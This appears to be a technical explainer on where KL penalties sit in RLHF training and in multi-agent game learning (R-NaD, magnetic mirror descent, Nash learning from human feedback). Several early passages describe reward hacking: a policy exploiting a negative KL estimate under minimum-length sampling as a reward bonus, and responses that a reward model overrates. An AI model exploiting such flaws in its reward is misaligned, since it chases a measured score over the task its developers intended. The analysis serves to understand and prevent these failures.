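InstructGPT combined a KL penalty in the reward with a second regularizer in the loss. According to Lambert, its developers added γ·E[log π(x)] to the objective, averaged over text from the original pretraining data, to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. They also tried raising only the KL coefficient, but this lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. A suitable γ restored it while lowering the reward only slightly.

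The pretraining term works better here because it acts directly on the text whose loss causes the problem. The KL penalty is computed only on responses to the training prompts, so it restrains useful changes there and protects other abilities only indirectly. But this comparison is about forgetting, not reward hacking. Like other forward-KL terms, the pretraining term does little to discourage a new response that the reward model overrates.

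### Collecting the penalty as a bonus

With ordinary sampling, the average of k1 is the reverse KL, which is never negative. The penalty can therefore raise the reward for a single response, but it can't raise a policy's average reward. This guarantee fails if the generation software alters the probabilities before sampling and the training code computes log-ratios from the unaltered ones. The *Training FAQ* in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library warns that a policy can then make the estimated KL negative. Since the total reward is r − β·KL, a negative estimate adds reward, and exploiting this can be easier than learning the task.

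A minimum length is one such setting. The software blocks the end-of-text marker until the response is long enough, so the policy must choose another token. If S and S_ref are the total probabilities that the policy and the reference give to the allowed tokens, the average log-ratio can fall as low as log(S/S_ref). If the policy gives the blocked marker a probability of 90% and the reference gives it 10%, this lower bound is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2 per token. With β = 0.05, 20 such tokens add a bonus of 2.2, more than twice the usual reward for a correct answer. By this formula, the bonus comes from raising the marker's probability, although the FAQ describes the policy as lowering it.

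A reward-side penalty is treated as a constant, so the optimizer cannot raise the marker's probability by differentiating the bonus. Training can still reinforce earlier tokens that lead to positions where the bonus is large, because those tokens receive credit for later rewards. A k2 or k3 loss avoids this exploit because its value is not part of the reward, and its gradient raises the probability of sampled tokens that have become too unlikely.

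A reward-side penalty normally encourages short responses, so a developer might set a minimum length. This can create the opposite incentive, because each forced token can earn a bonus until the minimum is reached. Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, with no minimum length and no filtering of unlikely tokens. Replacing negative estimates with zero would be a poor fix, because a reward-side penalty depends on its negative values.

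### Clipped log-ratios

Some training code clips the log-ratio to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme responses can't dominate an update. With τ = 5, the penalty stops growing once a response is 148 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. Clipping therefore gives k1 in the reward the same kind of ceiling as k3 in the loss, at βτ instead of β. Clipping is worse in the loss, because a k2 penalty on the clipped log-ratio has zero gradient beyond the threshold.

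Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the objective measured on a sample, with a learned reward and clipping, and the true objective. For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound has three parts:

```
sampling:      (1 + 2βτ)·(√(L/n) + √(L/(n·K)))
reward model:  √(1 + χ²)·ε
clipping:      β·E[max(|log(π/π_ref)| − τ, 0)]
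```

The number of prompts is n, the number of responses to each is K, and L is ½·log(4/δ), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The reward model's typical error on its training data is ε, and χ² measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that data. More samples shrink the first part but not the clipping error, because clipping changes the objective.

A smaller τ reduces the sampling error and increases the clipping error. Their sum is lowest when the share of clipped responses equals 2·(√(L/n) + √(L/(n·K))). At 95% confidence with four responses per prompt, this means clipping the most extreme 14% of log-ratios for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000. If the developer sets τ from the same sample, the theorem no longer strictly applies, so the rule is only a guideline.

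The bound offers little protection against a rare hack. Suppose the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses, and the new policy hacks 1% of the time with responses that the reference produces one time in a billion. The factor √(1 + χ²) is then about 316. With a typical reward-model error of 0.1, the bound allows a gap of about 32, even though the reward ranges from 0 to 1.

### Reading the penalty as an adversary

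A reward-side KL penalty also has an interpretation as training against errors in the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe a game in which the policy chooses its probabilities and an imaginary adversary subtracts an amount Δ from each response's reward. Δ can be negative, and the adversary has a budget:

```
E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1
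```

The average is over the reference policy's responses. The adversary lowers the policy's average reward the most by choosing Δ = β·log(π/π_ref), which is the k1 penalty, and the result is E[r] − β·KL. So if the true reward differs from the measured one by any Δ within the budget, the policy's average true reward is at least the value of the regularized objective. A larger β covers more errors but lowers this guaranteed value.

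In the earlier example, the rare answer has a reference probability of 10% and a reward of 1, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy chooses that answer 45% of the time. The adversary subtracts 0.753 from the rare answer's reward and adds 0.247 to the common one's, so both are now worth 0.247. The policy is guaranteed at least 0.247, but the reference would also earn 0.247 under these rewards, so the guarantee doesn't imply any improvement over the reference.

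Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a similar result for an entropy bonus and conclude that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward function it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues use a KL penalty towards the uniform policy and reach the opposite conclusion. When the number of actions is fixed, the bonus and the penalty differ only by a constant and give the same policy, but the constant changes which reward errors fall within the adversary's budget.

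The budget also excludes many ordinary reward errors. It requires the adversary to balance reductions with increases, so it does not cover a reward model that overrates some responses and is right about the rest. A standard inequality extends the guarantee to any error Δ at a cost:

```
true reward ≥ E[r] − β·KL − β·log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)]
```

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates a single hack by 1. If the hack's reference probability is one in a million, the last term is 0.002. If its reference probability is 10%, the term is 0.77. Doubling the error on the one-in-a-million hack raises the term from 0.002 to 0.62. The guarantee is therefore useful when the error is moderate and the reference rarely gives the response, but weak when the error is large or the response is common.

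The guarantee also depends on the penalty's form. In tasks with several steps, it includes the penalties from the whole episode, so a per-token loss that ignores later drift does not maximize it. With forward KL, the adversary does best by subtracting β·(1 − π_ref/π), plus a constant shared by all responses, from each response's reward. However common a hack becomes, this adversary can lower its reward by at most β more than it lowers the reward of a response whose probability has not changed.

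## Does the placement change how exploitable a strategy is in games?

In games, how exploitable a strategy is depends more on which policy the penalty pulls towards than on where the penalty is placed. A penalty towards a fixed reference policy, whether in the payoff or in the update, changes the equilibrium that learning reaches and leaves the strategy exploitable by an amount that shrinks as β does. A penalty towards the previous policy does not change the equilibrium, but the players may still cycle around it. The methods that work best either move the reference in stages or use both penalties.

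### Equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. These strategies are often random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always makes the same choice loses every round to an opponent who knows it.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as the average return of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each role:

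```
exploitability = ½·(the most player 1 can win against π_2
                    − the least player 2 can concede to π_1)
```

It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

In a lopsided version of matching pennies, for example, player 1 wins 1 if both players pick heads, wins 10 if both pick tails, and loses 1 if their choices differ. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 pick heads. Heads earns player 1 an average of 2q − 1 and tails earns 10 − 11q, so heads is better by 13q − 11. For player 2, heads is better by 11 − 13p. Neither player has a reason to change when both differences are zero, which happens when both pick heads 11/13 (84.6%) of the time.

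### Why learning can cycle

If player 2 picks heads too often, player 1 shifts towards heads. Player 2 then shifts towards tails to avoid matching. This makes the prize of 10 attractive, so player 1 shifts towards tails too. Player 2 returns to heads, and the cycle starts again.

A penalty towards the old policy does not prevent this. Suppose each player maximizes the average payoff minus KL(π‖π_old)/η, where η acts as a step size. As in single-agent training, the exact update scales each action's probability by exp(η × payoff). With very small steps, the log-odds of heads then change at these rates:

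```
log-odds(p):  13q − 11 = 13·(q − 11/13)
log-odds(q):  11 − 13p = −13·(p − 11/13)
```

The sum of the two players' KL divergences, each from the equilibrium strategy to the current one, changes at a rate equal to (p − 11/13) times the first rate plus (q − 11/13) times the second. These two products cancel, so the sum stays constant and the players circle the equilibrium forever.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, prove that in games with several moves and hidden information, learning keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point if the equilibrium gives every action some probability.

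Finite steps increase the total distance, because it is a convex function of the log-odds and each step moves in a direction where its slope is zero. Starting from an even split with η = 0.1, one step raises the distance from 0.528 to 0.578. A smaller η slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

For many learning rules, the average of all past strategies converges to equilibrium. But averaging neural networks is difficult, so researchers look for methods whose latest policy converges.

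### A penalty in the payoff

Subtracting β·log(π/π_ref) from each player's payoff, with an even split as the reference, is the same as adding an entropy bonus, up to a constant. This subtracts β·log-odds(p) from the first rate above and β·log-odds(q) from the second. The new terms always pull the strategies towards a single new equilibrium, and Perolat and colleagues prove that the total distance to it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βt), where t is time.

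The new equilibrium satisfies log-odds(p) = (13q − 11)/β and log-odds(q) = (11 − 13p)/β. Solving these gives the following strategies, with exploitability measured in the original game:

| Penalty | Player 1 picks heads | Player 2 picks heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Nash equilibrium) | 84.6% | 84.6% | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 83.2% | 85.8% | 0.03 |
| β = 1 | 67.5% | 90.2% | 0.23 |
| β = 10 | 43.1% | 63.2% | 1.59 |

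At β = 1, a best-responding player 1 wins 0.80 against player 2's strategy, and a best-responding player 2 concedes 0.35 to player 1's strategy. Half the difference is 0.23.

Player 2 moves away from an even split at β = 1, although the penalty pulls towards it. The penalty makes player 1 pick tails more often, which gives player 2 more reason to avoid losing 10.

At the new equilibrium, switching to a best response cannot raise a player's penalized payoff. For any β, the gain in ordinary payoff is therefore at most β times the best response's KL from the reference. If the reference is uniform over n actions, that KL is at most log n, so exploitability is at most β·log n. For β = 1 in the example, the bound is 0.69. If the reference gives the best response a probability of one in a million, the bound rises to 13.8β.

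### Moving the reference in stages

A smaller β gives a less exploitable equilibrium but slower convergence. Perolat and colleagues avoid this trade-off by moving the reference. Their method, later named Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards using the current reference. Player 1 receives the payoff minus β·log(π_1/π_1,ref) plus β·log(π_2/π_2,ref), and player 2 receives the negative of this total, so the game stays zero-sum.
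2. Let both players learn until they reach the equilibrium of the changed game.
3. Make that equilibrium the new reference.

The matching-pennies game with β = 1 and an even split as the first reference gives this sequence:

| Stage | Player 1 picks heads | Player 2 picks heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 90.2% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 91.5% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 87.9% | 87.4% | 0.21 |
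| 4 | 86.9% | 83.9% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 84.9% | 83.4% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0.03 |

Exploitability rises at stage 3 because mistakes involving the prize of 10 reduce a player's payoff more than other mistakes do. But the total KL distance to the Nash equilibrium falls at every stage, as Perolat and colleagues prove it must. Their proof of convergence covers games whose equilibria give every action positive probability, and they conjecture that convergence also holds in other games.

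R-NaD also pulls towards an earlier policy, but it spirals inwards because the reference stays fixed while the players adapt to each other. In the cycling update, each player responds only once to the opponent's old strategy before both references move. In single-agent training, resetting the reference removes the penalty's restraint in the long run. In R-NaD this is the purpose of the resets, because it removes the distortion the penalty causes.

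*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) uses R-NaD to train DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. The reward includes the opponent's penalty as well as the player's own, so a player gains by steering towards positions where the opponent departs from the reference. After a fixed number of learning steps, the latest policy becomes the reference, and the reward shifts gradually from the old version to the new one.

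DeepNash's trained policy still gave small probabilities to bad moves, so the researchers added further training and filters to remove them. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and over 97% of games against other programs. These results show strong play, but they don't establish low exploitability. That would require finding a best response, and Stratego is too large for that.

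### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, use both penalties in each update. Their method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), calls the reference policy a magnet and maximizes

```
E[Q] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_old)
```

where Q is the value of each action against the opponent's current policy. The solution is

```
π_new ∝ [π_old · π_ref^(βη) · exp(ηQ)]^(1/(1 + βη))
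```

The reference term stops the cycling, and the old-policy term limits the size of each step. In a game with one decision, if the largest payoff has size L and η is at most β/L², the distance to the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + βη at every step. In the matching-pennies game, where L is 10, using the largest allowed η guarantees that the distance halves within about 70 steps at β = 1 and within about 6,900 at β = 0.1.

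Sokota and colleagues also prove that moving the reference penalty from the update into the payoff gives the same sequence of policies, with the step size changed from η to η/(1 + βη). In a one-decision game, the placement of this penalty therefore doesn't affect the final exploitability.

The placement can matter in longer games, because later penalties affect the value of earlier actions only when the penalty is in the payoff. Sokota and colleagues tried both placements in four small games while gradually reducing β, and learning converged towards a Nash equilibrium in each case.

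*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) contrasts R-NaD, which puts the penalty in the reward, with MMD, which puts it in the policy update. It notes that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while MMD's exploitability stays above zero. But according to the derivations above, this gap comes from MMD's fixed magnet, not from the placement. When Sokota and colleagues made the magnet slowly follow the policy, MMD also approached a Nash equilibrium in the small games, though they have not proved that it always does.

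### Games between language models

The same methods apply when the players are language models and the payoff is a preference. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), two policies answer the same prompt, and a preference model gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

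This changes the goal when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, answer 1 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 2, each about two-thirds of the time. If answer 1 has a slight overall advantage, a policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward always gives answer 1. A rival policy that always gives answer 2 beats it in about two-thirds of comparisons. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time.

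Nash-MD trains the current policy by comparing its answers with those of a mixture of the current and initial policies. The mixture multiplies powers of their probabilities, as the MMD update does, so the method doesn't need to store past policies. Munos and colleagues prove that, when each answer has its own adjustable probability, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a game that penalizes divergence from the initial policy. That equilibrium can still be exploitable in the original preference game. They also tested the approach on summarization, with another language model judging pairs of systems, but the resulting win rates don't measure performance against a best response.

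*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies simple self-play, which is equivalent to an online version of IPO. It proves that the latest policy converges but finds a possible weakness in training stability. To address this, it places self-play inside a proximal-point method, which, like R-NaD, solves a series of problems that each pull the policy towards the previous solution.

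### Measured exploitability

Perolat and colleagues tested the payoff penalty with neural networks on Leduc poker, a small card game. They gradually lowered β from 1 to 0.05 and got an exploitability of 0.05. The best earlier result, from NFSP, was 0.06. Learning sometimes diverged when β was too low. Resetting the reference every 75,000 steps let them use a much higher β.

Sokota and colleagues used two larger games, versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. They estimated exploitability by training an opponent against each finished policy, so the true values may be higher.

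| Policy | 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, default settings | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| NFSP | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| MMD | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The PPO code penalized distance from the old policy, but its default entropy coefficient was zero, so it had no entropy bonus to stop the policy from cycling. This fits the theory, although the researchers tuned MMD's penalties and left PPO at its defaults.

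Rudolph and colleagues then gave PPO a fairer test. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of distinct decision situations, and compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three seeds each, then retrained the best five with ten new seeds each. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

Tuned PPO performed about as well as MMD and a third policy gradient method, PPG. No method based on best responses or regret did better. Entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, while the defaults in common libraries range from 0 to 0.01. PPO's poor reputation in these games may therefore come largely from using too small an entropy bonus.

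R-NaD sometimes matched the three policy gradient methods but usually had higher exploitability. R-NaD puts its penalty in the reward and the other three put an entropy bonus in the actor's loss, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement, because R-NaD also uses a different policy update, a different value estimator and a moving reference. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that longer training or settings outside their search could change the ranking. The coefficients are not directly comparable, because the PPO code normalizes its advantages before adding the entropy bonus. A direct test would keep one algorithm and one reference schedule, move only the penalty, and tune β separately for each placement.
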